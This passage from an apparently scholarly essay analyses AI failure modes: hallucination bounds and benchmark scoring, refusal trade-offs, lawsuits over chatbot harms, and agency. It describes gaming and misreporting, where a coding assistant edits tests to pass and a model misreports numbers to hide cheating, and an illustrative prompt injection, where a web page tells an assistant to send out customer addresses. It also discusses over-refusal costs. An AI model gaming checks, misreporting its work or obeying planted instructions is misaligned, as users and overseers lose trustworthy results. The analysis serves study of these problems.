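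The proof covers both kinds of mistake the sorter can make. If the sorter accepts a tenth of all falsehoods, the model gives each of those a probability above 1/|E|, so at least a tenth of the model's output is false. If the sorter rejects valid statements, the model has given too little probability to statements in the training text. A well-calibrated model must then spread the missing probability over other unlikely statements, and nearly all of those are false when falsehoods far outnumber truths.

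For a model that answers prompts, the bound becomes

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ,

where |V_c| and |E_c| are the numbers of valid and false responses to a prompt c. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the sorter gets 20% of birthday statements wrong and δ is zero, at least 39% of the model's responses about birthdays will be false.

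Pretraining tends to keep the calibration error δ small, because if scaling some of a model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, training would make that adjustment. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from regularities, but nothing about a person's name predicts their birthday. Einstein's birthday appears in many texts, while an ordinary person's may appear only once, in an obituary. The singleton rate is Kalai and colleagues' term for the share of training examples whose subject appears exactly once. If it is 20% for birthdays, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions.

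The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birds on a birdwatcher's list belong to species seen only once, there is about a one-in-five chance that the next bird will be a new species. Similarly, many birthdays seen once imply many birthdays never seen, and a base model will supply dates for those too, because people who write about birthdays usually give a date. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

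err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the singleton rate and N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, at least 18% of the responses about birthdays are false. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version, without prompts or "I don't know", in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

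Models can hallucinate even when they have the information they need. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, although the question contained everything needed to count them. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and counted one. Models can also hallucinate by repeating errors from their training text.

### Credit for guessing

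Developers could use later training to teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or none. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly would score 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". On such a test, guessing raises the model's expected score as long as the guess has any chance of being right.

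Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With t = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points. (They print 2, which does not fit their formula.) The same guess then earns

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6

points on average, so the model does better to abstain. Answering pays only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

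Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers tune their models to do well on such tests. This is plausible, but they did not retrain a model under different scoring to see whether it would hallucinate less.

The scoring rule can change which model looks best. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on difficult factual questions, deducting a point for each wrong answer and nothing for abstaining. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, 68%, and its net score of 46 implies it got 22% wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Its published results imply it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and gave no answer or only a partial one to the rest. The table shows what the same answers would earn under other rules.

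| Deduction for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | about 59 |
| 1 point (t = 0.5) | 46 | 54 |
| 3 points (t = 0.75) | about 2 | about 45 |

Fable scores higher than Carbon if errors carry no penalty, but Carbon scores much higher if they carry a large one. Fable might have abstained more often if it had been answering under a three-point penalty.

Scores on this benchmark have risen quickly. The leading models scored slightly above 0 when Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it in November 2025, and the company has since removed the questions that became too easy.

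### Error rates in 2026

Published hallucination rates are hard to compare because they use different denominators. Artificial Analysis divides a model's wrong answers by the number of questions it did not get right. By that measure, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Fable 5.1's figures imply a rate of about 69%, although only 22% of all its responses were wrong.

Invented software packages may matter more to a programmer. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) collected about 40,000 responses from each of five models and checked the packages they mentioned. Depending on the model, between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages did not exist. The best of these models did about as well as the best from 2024. GPT-5.4-mini nevertheless had the smallest share of responses containing an invented package, 2.15%, mainly because it refused 31.51%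 of the prompts.

Rates are much higher on questions chosen to be hard. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) tested models in long conversations about law, medicine, research and coding, and required them to cite sources. Claude Opus 4.5 still hallucinated in about 30% of cases with web search and 60% without it. Often the source was real but did not support the claim.

*HalluWorld* (2026) tested models on tasks at a computer terminal. Models that reason before answering hallucinated at rates of 5.9% to 21.0%, compared with 26.3% to 56.5% for the others. Part of this gap arose because the reasoning models could write far longer responses. Most models did worst when the right response was to admit uncertainty.

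Language models still get some easy questions wrong. The leading model scored 92.4% on a Google DeepMind test of whether models get such questions right every time, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

### What the falsehood fails at

Suppose the shop's assistant tells the programmer to install a package for looking up tax rates. The name sounds right, but no such package exists. How we classify this error depends on which candidate function we judge it by.

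If the assistant's purpose is to predict the next token, it is working correctly. A good predictor with limited data should give some probability to every plausible name, just as a good forecaster sometimes gives a 30% chance of rain on a day that stays dry. A perfect predictor would never invent a package if its training text contained no errors, but Kalai and colleagues note that such a predictor would need a prohibitive amount of data. In Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting*, Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu judge chatbots by that predictive purpose and write that one that puts the population of Mars at 2.5 billion is behaving "exactly as it was designed to".

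If the assistant's purpose is to score well on tests, inventing a package counts as a success whenever the grader fails to notice. When the grader does notice, the model scores no lower than if it had abstained, so guessing still raises its average score.

If the assistant's purpose is to inform users, it has failed. This standard matters to the programmer, who bought a tool to help with software and will judge it by whether the package exists. Developers also accept this standard when they train models to give correct answers and sell them as sources of information.

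Hallucination has to be judged against the truth, though some definitions use a different standard. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, a fact is a statement that belongs to the range of documents the training text comes from. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates in this sense if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. Fan and colleagues count a statement as hallucinated if neither the model's stored knowledge nor the documents it was given support the statement. By either definition, a model that repeats an error from its training text has not hallucinated, but it has still misinformed the user.

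### Dysfunction or design error?

An invented package is usually not a dysfunction, since every copy of the same weights is about as likely to produce one. The case for dysfunction is stronger for a part of the model. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026) explains that Anthropic's researchers found a circuit in one Claude model that produces "I don't know" by default. A signal that a name is familiar switches the circuit off. Sometimes the model does not have the answer even though the name is familiar, and it makes one up. The signal has then failed at what seems to be its function, but every copy of the model contains the same unreliable signal, so replacing one copy with another would not help.

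Whether the shared tendency is a design error depends on whether the developer could have avoided it with reasonable effort. No developer can train a model on facts that nobody wrote down, so some gaps in its knowledge are unavoidable, but developers can often prevent it from giving an answer anyway. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates were a sign that it lacked the correct one, and researchers already use such inconsistency to detect hallucinations.

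A model that abstains more often will also withhold some right answers. A lawyer may accept that, while someone looking for ideas may prefer a model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues' proposal would reduce this conflict, since a model that adjusted to a stated level of confidence could serve both. The birthday question included such a level, "if you know", and the model did not follow it, which is a design error on any reasonable view of what the model was for.

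Developers sometimes describe hallucination as a side effect. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) quotes Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind calling it an "unintended byproduct" of creativity. This would make it a misfunction, like the heat from the Olympus cameras. The description fits a story-writing tool that occasionally states a falsehood as fact, but not a tool for answering questions, because the false answer is what that tool was used to produce.

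### Is truthfulness a phantom function?

All these classifications assume that a language model can inform people. If no model could, truthfulness would be a phantom function, like a talisman's supposed power to help people have children.

Models answer many factual questions truthfully, far more often than they would by chance. In a small study limited to his own biography, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models, and several, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the GPT-5 family, made no false claims.

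Answering every question without ever being wrong is a different task, and no model can do it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, explains that some questions have no answer that anyone could find. A company that advertised a model as an infallible source on everything would be promising something impossible.

*Language Without Propositions* (2026) discusses a more ambitious proof that uses a method called diagonalization. The proof starts with a numbered list of all possible language models and another of all possible questions. The right answer to question 1 is defined as something other than what model 1 answers, the right answer to question 2 as something other than what model 2 answers, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once, and in a more elaborate version of the proof, every model is wrong infinitely often.

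The proof is valid, but it has little bearing on questions about birthdays. *Language Without Propositions* objects that the proof cannot explain why models err on ordinary questions that do not involve self-reference. Infinitely many errors can also be a tiny share of all answers, just as there are infinitely many square numbers even though they are rare among large numbers. The proof also allows only one correct output for each question, so "I don't know" usually counts as an error.

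A model that can abstain need not make errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers only what its calculator and its database of questions and answers cover, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This is consistent with their bound because the program is a badly calibrated model of ordinary text, which makes δ large. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

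That program would have little practical value, however. Kalai and colleagues cite other theorems showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model with the breadth people want may therefore always make some errors, but the theorems do not imply that it must make as many as current models do.

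Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* that the transformer, the network design behind most language models, has no option to abstain because it must always produce another token. But a model can abstain by producing the tokens for "I don't know". Gemini 4 Carbon gave no answer or only a partial one to more than a third of the questions on the Artificial Analysis benchmark.

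*Language Without Propositions* makes the deeper objection that models have no internal representation of whole statements as true or false, so truth cannot guide what they write. On this view, their true answers are a by-product of plausibility. Yet Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity helps to predict whether its answer is correct. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports interventions on the choice between answering and abstaining in ten small open models. Moderate interventions lowered the rate of false commitments in all ten, in one case from 38% to about 15%. These signals may track familiarity more than truth, as the one in Claude seems to, but they are enough to make a model more truthful. By the test used for talismans, truthfulness is therefore an unreliable function of language models rather than a phantom one.

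### Bullshit, confabulation and other names

Many critics think the word "hallucination" is a mistake. Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed the best-known alternative in "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024). They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished liars, who care about the truth enough to hide it, from bullshitters, who do not care whether what they say is true. On their view, ChatGPT produces true and false statements by the same process, which is designed to produce text that sounds human, so the false ones are not lapses from a normal concern with truth. They call this "soft" bullshit, which requires no intention to deceive.

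*Language Without Propositions* replies that human bullshitters understand the norm they ignore and could tell the truth if they wanted to, while a model has no concept of truth to disregard. Bergstrom and Ogbunu answer that the intent can belong to the designers, if they build a system to impress people without taking care to make it accurate. This version of the thesis comes close to classifying hallucination as a design error.

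The bullshit thesis describes a base model well, because pretraining rewards a likely continuation whether or not it is true. It is less convincing for a model that abstains selectively. When Gemini 4 Carbon answers a question, it is right about 93% of the time. If it abstained at random, it would presumably be right about as often on the questions it skipped, so its accuracy if it answered every question would be far above the benchmark's best, 68%. It must therefore abstain mainly on questions it would have got wrong, which a speaker with no regard for truth would not do.

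Older models are less selective about which questions they answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked several open models about concepts that do not exist. The models made up answers 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, but 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Those that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so some of their apparent honesty was a general tendency to abstain.

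Another candidate is "confabulation", the medical term for unknowingly filling a gap in memory with a false recollection. It fits the invented birthday better than "hallucination", because the model lacks a fact and has not misperceived anything. Bergstrom and Ogbunu consider it an improvement but object that, in medicine, both words imply a mental malfunction.

The choice of word can also affect who gets the blame. In United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’*, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that "hallucination" makes a predictable technical failure sound like a human quirk and excuses developers. Pantsar and Fabry's *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* is part of the same debate. Whichever of these names we use, we still need the tests for a design error or a dysfunction. "Hallucination" does little harm if we treat it as a label for the output and not as a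 diagnosis.

### When a false statement would be a lie

A liar, in Frankfurt's sense, knows the truth and tries to lead the listener away from it. DeepSeek-V3 apparently did not have the correct birthday, so its answers were not lies. To call a model's false statement a lie, we would need evidence that the model had the right information and made the false statement because the statement would mislead someone.

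The misreported numbers that peralice described are a better candidate for deception, because Claude Fable 5.2 had the right numbers in its code. Carelessness could still explain a single wrong number. But careless errors shouldn't favor one direction, and they should be just as common when the model has nothing to hide. If the false numbers nearly always concealed cheating, and disappeared when the model had solved the task honestly, carelessness would be a poor explanation. Whether a model can intend to deceive also depends on what counts as an agent.

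### When the user is at fault

*Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* separates hallucinations caused by unclear or misleading prompts from those caused by the model itself. Ackermann and Emanuilov give the example of a user who asks how Aristotle's lessons from Galileo influenced his philosophy, although Aristotle lived many centuries before Galileo. A model that accepts the premise has been misled, but the user has not misused it. People ask questions about things they don't know, so a tool for informing them should be able to handle honest mistakes. It would be misuse if the user asked for a fictional court case and then presented it as real.

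More often, the user is at fault for relying on the answer. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had counted 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 after submitting briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. A lawyer can check in minutes whether a case exists, has a professional duty to do so, and by 2026 almost certainly knew the risk. The model still failed to inform its user, but the lawyer is to blame for the false citation in the brief.

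Other checks take too long to expect of everyone. Fan and colleagues asked two graduate students to verify over 120 claims in ten answers about research papers. The work took about ten hours because the students had to understand the papers first. A patient who follows a link to a real medical guideline may reasonably assume that it supports the chatbot's advice, especially if the company presents citations as a reason to trust the answers.

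The shop's programmer can usually rely on the assistant for the name of a package, because trying to install a package with a made-up name produces an error message, unless someone has published a malicious package under that name. A wrong tax rate produces no error and would affect every order, so the programmer should look up the official rate, which is easy to find.

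## Classifying harmful compliance: where misuse begins and ends

The shop overcharged its customers by accident. Suppose instead that its owner wants to overcharge them, and asks the assistant to add a dollar to every order and label it as tax. The assistant writes code that works, and it passes the tests without cheating. The owner has used the assistant to commit fraud. Many people would also say that the assistant should have refused, although we don't usually expect a tool to refuse what its user asks.

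### What makes a use improper

Floridi and colleagues trace malfunction to gaps between the function a designer intends and the purpose a user perceives. Such a gap can also mean that the user is at fault, so we need a standard of proper use to tell malfunction from misuse.

Houkes and Vermaas judge use by the maker's plan. The plan for a stepladder is to open it fully, stand it on level ground and climb it facing the steps. Someone who lays it flat between two chairs as a scaffold departs from that plan.

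On Preston's theory, established practice matters more than the makers' intentions. Manufacturers of cotton swabs, for example, warn customers not to put swabs in their ears, but many customers buy them to do just that. Cleaning ears is improper by the manufacturers' plan, but it is an established practice and may help explain why factories make so many swabs.

A use can also be improper because the user lacks permission from an owner, a seller or the law. An employee who takes the company van to the beach drives it as its makers intended and as people normally drive vans, so the use is improper only because the employer did not allow it.

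Nobody has reason to object to a harmless use that departs from both plan and practice, such as putting a plate under a potted plant. Calling a use "misuse" normally shifts blame to the user. The user deserves that blame only if they broke a rule they could reasonably have followed or took a risk a sensible person would have avoided. The shop's owner, who broke the law to cheat customers, clearly deserves it.

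Some misuse is foreseeable, which broadly means that the maker can reasonably expect it, though statutes define the term differently. For example, small children will put toys in their mouths. A toy maker can make the parts too big to swallow, and the child's mistake does not excuse a maker that fails to do so.

### Proper use of a general-purpose model

All these standards give weaker guidance for a language model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Randall Dipert reserves the word "artifact" for tools whose makers intend people to recognize them as tools, such as standard claw hammers. Someone who has never seen a hammer can guess a good deal about its use from the handle and the head. A chatbot's blank text box accepts any sentence, and its developer sells it as useful for almost anything. Few requests depart from so broad a plan, and the owner's request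 for a change to the tax software is well within it.

Practice is also an unreliable guide. It changes quickly, as it did when people began to ask ChatGPT for personal advice, and a common practice can still be bad. If half of a chatbot's users had it write fake reviews, that would be an established use but still a misuse.

Developers rely heavily on their terms of use to define misuse. But a company writes its own terms and can forbid whatever might lead to a lawsuit. Suppose a company sells a chatbot for answering questions, and its terms forbid relying on the answers. Every ordinary customer would then be misusing the product, which is absurd. A term should shift blame to users only if they can follow it and still use the product for the purpose it is sold for. The user's age and state of mind also matter, because a rule does little to protect someone who cannot understand or follow it.

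### Obeying and refusing

If the owner's request gave the assistant a derived function, the assistant was supposed to add the dollar, and it succeeded. But developers also train models to refuse some requests, by fine-tuning them on dangerous requests paired with refusals and by rewarding refusals in reinforcement learning. If the shop's assistant went through such training, it also had the function of refusing to help with fraud, and it failed at that. In that case, the event was both misuse by the owner and a malfunction of the assistant.

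People seem willing to accept both verdicts. Carro and Lagnado's participants put most of the blame on the user who ordered the hacking, but still gave the AI a good share of it.

On Millikan's theory, refusal is at least a derived function, because the developer intends it. It may also be a direct function, if the developer kept and copied earlier models partly because they refused dangerous requests. On Preston's theory, refusal is a proper function of the product only if it helps explain why companies keep making such models. This explanation is plausible for a model that banks and schools buy, but less so for one that customers choose because it refuses almost nothing.

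A developer cannot excuse a model's failure to refuse merely by pointing out that the request was malicious. Similarly, a burglar who forces a door lock has done wrong, but the lock's maker cannot excuse the lock by pointing to the burglar, because a lock is meant to keep burglars out.

Baker's definition of malfunction requires a competent operator who tries to use the artifact for its function. The operator of a model's refusals is the company that deploys them, not the fraudster, who isn't trying to use the model to refuse fraud. Similarly, the operator of a lock is the householder, who is using it even while asleep, not the burglar. Malicious requests are among the conditions that a model's refusals are designed for.

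A model that helps with fraud when someone asks once, in plain words, is badly designed, like a lock that opens with a bank card. If someone spends days disguising the request before getting an answer, the model may have worked as well as any comparable model could. No lock keeps everyone out, and one that holds for 20 minutes against a drill may have done all that anyone could reasonably expect.

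A served copy of a model dysfunctions if it alone answers dangerous requests because a filter has failed. The model has a design error if every copy answers them and comparable training would have prevented this.

Floridi and colleagues would probably call the fraud code a misfunction instead of a failure at a second function. Their view has an advantage, since a model that refused every request would never help with fraud but would be useless. We can also account for this by defining the second function more exactly, as refusing harmful requests while answering the others. In either case, the developer is at fault only if it could reasonably have avoided the harm.

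Some models are not meant to refuse harmful requests. If someone downloads a model and retrains it to remove its refusals, the altered version does not malfunction when it obeys a criminal. The people who altered and used it are to blame. The developer might also be criticized for releasing the weights, but that concerns the developer's decision, not how the altered model performed.

### What the person asking knew

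Harmful requests also come from people who mean no harm to anyone else, and sometimes from people who are not users at all.

A malicious user, such as the owner of the shop, knows that the result will be harmful and wants it. In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

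Whatever the merits of that case, the argument identifies a real limit. A bank clerk and a swindler could use exactly the same words to ask a chatbot for a polite letter inviting an elderly customer to call about his account. A model that sees only those words cannot tell the two requests apart. It therefore cannot answer every legitimate request and refuse every malicious one, though it can catch most requests whose wording reveals a malicious purpose.

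A vulnerable user is someone whose age, illness or distress makes an exchange more dangerous for them than for most people. They may ask for help hurting themselves, or the model may encourage a delusion even though they asked for nothing harmful. Blaming them for misuse is usually wrong, because the condition that puts them at risk also makes it harder for them to use the product carefully. The model may have more evidence than in the case of the letter, since distressed people often reveal their distress over many messages.

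A vulnerable user can still act with malice. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fueled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a plan to help her murder him. If the allegations are accurate, the woman misused the chatbot at the end, but its earlier replies had helped to form her purpose. Those replies and the plan therefore need separate classifications.

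An unwitting user does not know that the request is dangerous. Someone who wants a stronger cleaning fluid might ask how much of each product to use when mixing two that together give off a poisonous gas. This is an ordinary use of a tool for answering questions, and the user needs a warning more than a refusal. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegations that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive, and that it was in effect practicing medicine without a license. The licensing objection would apply even if the schedule had no factual errors, so the parents are objecting to compliance and not only to hallucination.

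A third party can also plant instructions where a model will read them. Suppose the shop's assistant consults a web page to repair the tax software, and the page contains a hidden instruction to send the customers' addresses to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, it has complied with a harmful request, but the programmer didn't make that request and did nothing wrong. The assistant has also failed at following instructions, since it was supposed to follow the programmer's instructions and not the page author's. In the owner's fraud, by contrast, the assistant followed the right person's instructions, and its only failure was that it didn't refuse.

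| Source of the harmful request | Did the user misuse the model? | What the model may have failed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Yes | Refuse a request that showed its purpose |
| Vulnerable user | Usually not | Recognize distress, refuse dangerous help and guide the person to support |
| Unwitting user | No | Warn the user, or refuse |
| Third party who plants instructions | No | Follow only the user's instructions |

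### What refusals cost

A developer can make a model refuse more, but it will then refuse more legitimate requests too. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. A rule that refuses 95% of the malicious requests and 1% of the legitimate ones would block 95 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones. Fewer than one in 100 of its refusals would stop a malicious request.

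In general, if m is the share of requests that are malicious, s the share of those that the rule catches, and f the share of legitimate requests that it refuses, the share of refusals that are correct is

ms / (ms + (1 − m)f).

Here m is only 0.0001, so even a small f outweighs the other terms. A test with equal numbers of malicious and legitimate requests would not show this. With 500 of each, the same rule would refuse 475 malicious requests and 5 legitimate ones, and 99% of its refusals would be correct.

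Now compare a more lenient rule, which catches 80% of malicious requests and wrongly refuses 0.1% of the rest.

| Rule | Malicious requests refused | Malicious requests answered | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95 | 5 | 9,999 |
| Lenient | 80 | 20 | about 1,000 |

The strict rule stops 15 more malicious requests and refuses about 9,000 more legitimate ones, or about 600 for each extra malicious request. It is worth having if answering a malicious request does, on average, more than 600 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. If a wrong refusal wastes five minutes, that means more harm than wasting 50 hours. Helping with a weapon that could kill many people does far more harm than that, but helping with an insulting poem doesn't, so a sensible developer will be strict about some subjects and lenient about others. The harm of a wrong refusal varies too, and refusing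 to tell a nurse whether a dose is dangerous could do much more harm than wasting five minutes.

Malicious users can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who made 14 attempts would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one wording may refuse similar ones, but a person can also learn from each refusal. The rate of harmful compliance per request can therefore be low even if most determined people eventually succeed. A company can reduce that risk by looking for repeated attempts from the same account.

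Refusal can be much more common than in this example. GPT-5.4-mini refused almost a third of the prompts in the study of invented software packages, although that study tested code and didn't measure how well the model recognizes dangerous requests. To judge a model's refusals, a buyer needs its rates of harmful compliance and wrong refusal from the same version with the same settings, because a developer can make either rate very low by letting the other rise.

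### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and helped him plan his death. In the complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and deny that it was a glitch.

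In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, as quoted by Futurism, OpenAI attributed the harm, to the extent that anything caused it, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. A first answer to a lawsuit often lists every defense the defendant might want later, so this is weak evidence of what OpenAI would emphasize at trial. But the terms in the list correspond to different standards, and some are more convincing than others.

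Calling the use "unauthorized" means that OpenAI did not permit it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* describes this part of the defense. Adam may well have broken OpenAI's rules, but a rule against seeking help with suicide does little to deter a teenager who is already considering it, and the people most likely to break the rule are the ones a safeguard is supposed to protect.

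OpenAI surely did not intend anyone to use ChatGPT in this way, but toy makers do not intend children to swallow the parts either. Calling a use "unintended" is therefore a weak defense unless the use was also unforeseeable.

"Unforeseeable" is the hardest claim to accept. According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages. If so, OpenAI must have foreseen that users would mention suicide, because it had built a system to flag it. OpenAI could still argue that it did not foresee how such conversations would develop over several months.

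The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025). This works better as a claim about design than as a definition of proper use. If ChatGPT encouraged Adam because OpenAI had built it to be agreeable and to keep people talking, then it did not break down, and every copy had the same fault. As a definition of proper use, the reply is too broad, because it implies that nobody can misuse a chatbot that answers, including the shop's owner.

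OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's account that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. His parents count 1,275 times that ChatGPT mentioned suicide. Neither number is strong evidence, because a safeguard can work 100 times and fail when it matters most, and a reply that urges someone to call a crisis line may also mention suicide. The important questions are what ChatGPT wrote when Adam asked for dangerous help and whether its replies got worse as the conversations grew longer.

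The full transcripts could show that. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the complaint used selected portions of the chats and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy joined the case with 11 other suits and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported joining the cases, while Adam's father had opposed it. Lawyers for other families had asked for the order. In their memorandum, they treat ChatGPT as a defective product and object to its memory for intimate details, humanlike manner, flattery and tendency to prolong conversations. Most of these features also make a chatbot pleasant to use, so the families will probably have to show that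 OpenAI could have made ChatGPT safer without spoiling it for everyone else.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions parental controls, which the company introduced in September 2025, and new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. These later changes suggest that more protection was possible, but they do not establish how much it would have helped Adam or whether OpenAI should have known to introduce it earlier.

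In August 2026, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Four more private suits followed on October 14, including one concerning Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. The group behind these suits expects them to join the same proceeding. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco on December 1.

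Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, including to parents. If the states prove this, it would weaken a defense of misuse. Customers can justifiably expect more protection from a product advertised as safe, and a parent who believes the advertisement has less reason to supervise a child's use of it.

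### Sexualized images made with Grok

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X, to turn photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualized images. Many of these users plainly did wrong, and X warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Regulators turned to the product. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X in January, and later that month the European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service.

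X's comparison of prompting Grok to uploading an image is right about the user, who is responsible for the request, but it leaves out the company's different role. Someone who uploads an image has already made or found it, whereas someone who prompts Grok supplies a photograph and a sentence, and the company's own product makes the new image. The victims were also often not the users. When a stranger used Grok to alter a woman's photograph, blaming the stranger's misuse does not answer her complaint about the product.

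These requests were much easier to recognize than the swindler's letter, because the photograph seemed to show a real person and the user wanted her undressed, even if a model could not determine whether she had consented. Legitimate users would lose little if a model refused all such requests. In mid-January, X announced that it had restricted Grok's ability to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, which is good evidence that the company could have reduced the harm earlier without extraordinary effort.

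If xAI had trained Grok to refuse these requests, its refusals failed. If it had not, the lack of a safeguard was a design error rather than a failed refusal. In either case, the users who made the images misused Grok. X could suspend individual accounts, but only a change to the product could stop other people from doing the same thing.

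## When a harmful output counts as an agent's conduct

When the shop's programmer complains that the assistant cheated, the programmer assumes that the assistant was trying to achieve something and that editing the test succeeded by the assistant's own standard. To call the edit a tool failure or misuse, the programmer would need only standards that come from people, such as the developer's purposes and the rules for users.

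If so, locking the test files may not solve the problem, because the assistant could make the tax software return $8 only for the $100 order in the test.

### One edit under three descriptions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances people take to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, they rely on what it is made of and the laws of physics. In the design stance, they rely on what it is built to do, as when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing anything about its circuits. In the intentional stance, they treat it as having beliefs and desires and expect it to act rationally on them, as when someone playing against a chess program expects it to protect its queen.

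Each stance gives a different description of the edit to the tax test, and all three could be accurate. Physically, currents ran through chips, and nothing went wrong, because currents obey the same laws in a faulty machine as in a working one. In terms of design, training rewarded whatever made tests pass, so the edit resulted from a badly chosen reward. In terms of beliefs and desires, the assistant wanted the tests to pass, had failed to repair the software, and chose the easier method of editing the test.

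However, we can describe almost anything as having desires. We can say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm, but this adds nothing, because the sensor and the switch already explain everything the thermostat does. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher List (2024) therefore counts a system as an intentional agent only when we can't explain its behavior without treating it as one.

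List argues that dismissing an AI system as just an algorithm confuses levels of description. A computer is also just electricity flowing through microchips, but software engineers still have to describe its software, and a person is also a system of neurons. The test depends partly on what we know, since researchers who could trace every step inside a network might have less need to mention its aims. But neuroscience could likewise reduce our need to mention people's aims, and we would hardly conclude that people had stopped acting.

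### What a system needs to be an agent

Luciano Floridi, who helped to develop the definition of dysfunction, describes systems like ChatGPT as "agency without intelligence". According to Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, his idea of agency requires only that a system can act without outside control. The shop's assistant easily meets this requirement, but it also meets it when it invents a software package, so agency in this sense cannot distinguish cheating from an honest error.

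Barandiaran and Almendros object that not every output is an action. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, but being blown toward it by the wind is not. They apply three stricter criteria, which Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set out in 2009:

- Individuality: the system produces or sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
- Normativity: it has norms of its own, because some conditions keep it going and others would destroy it.
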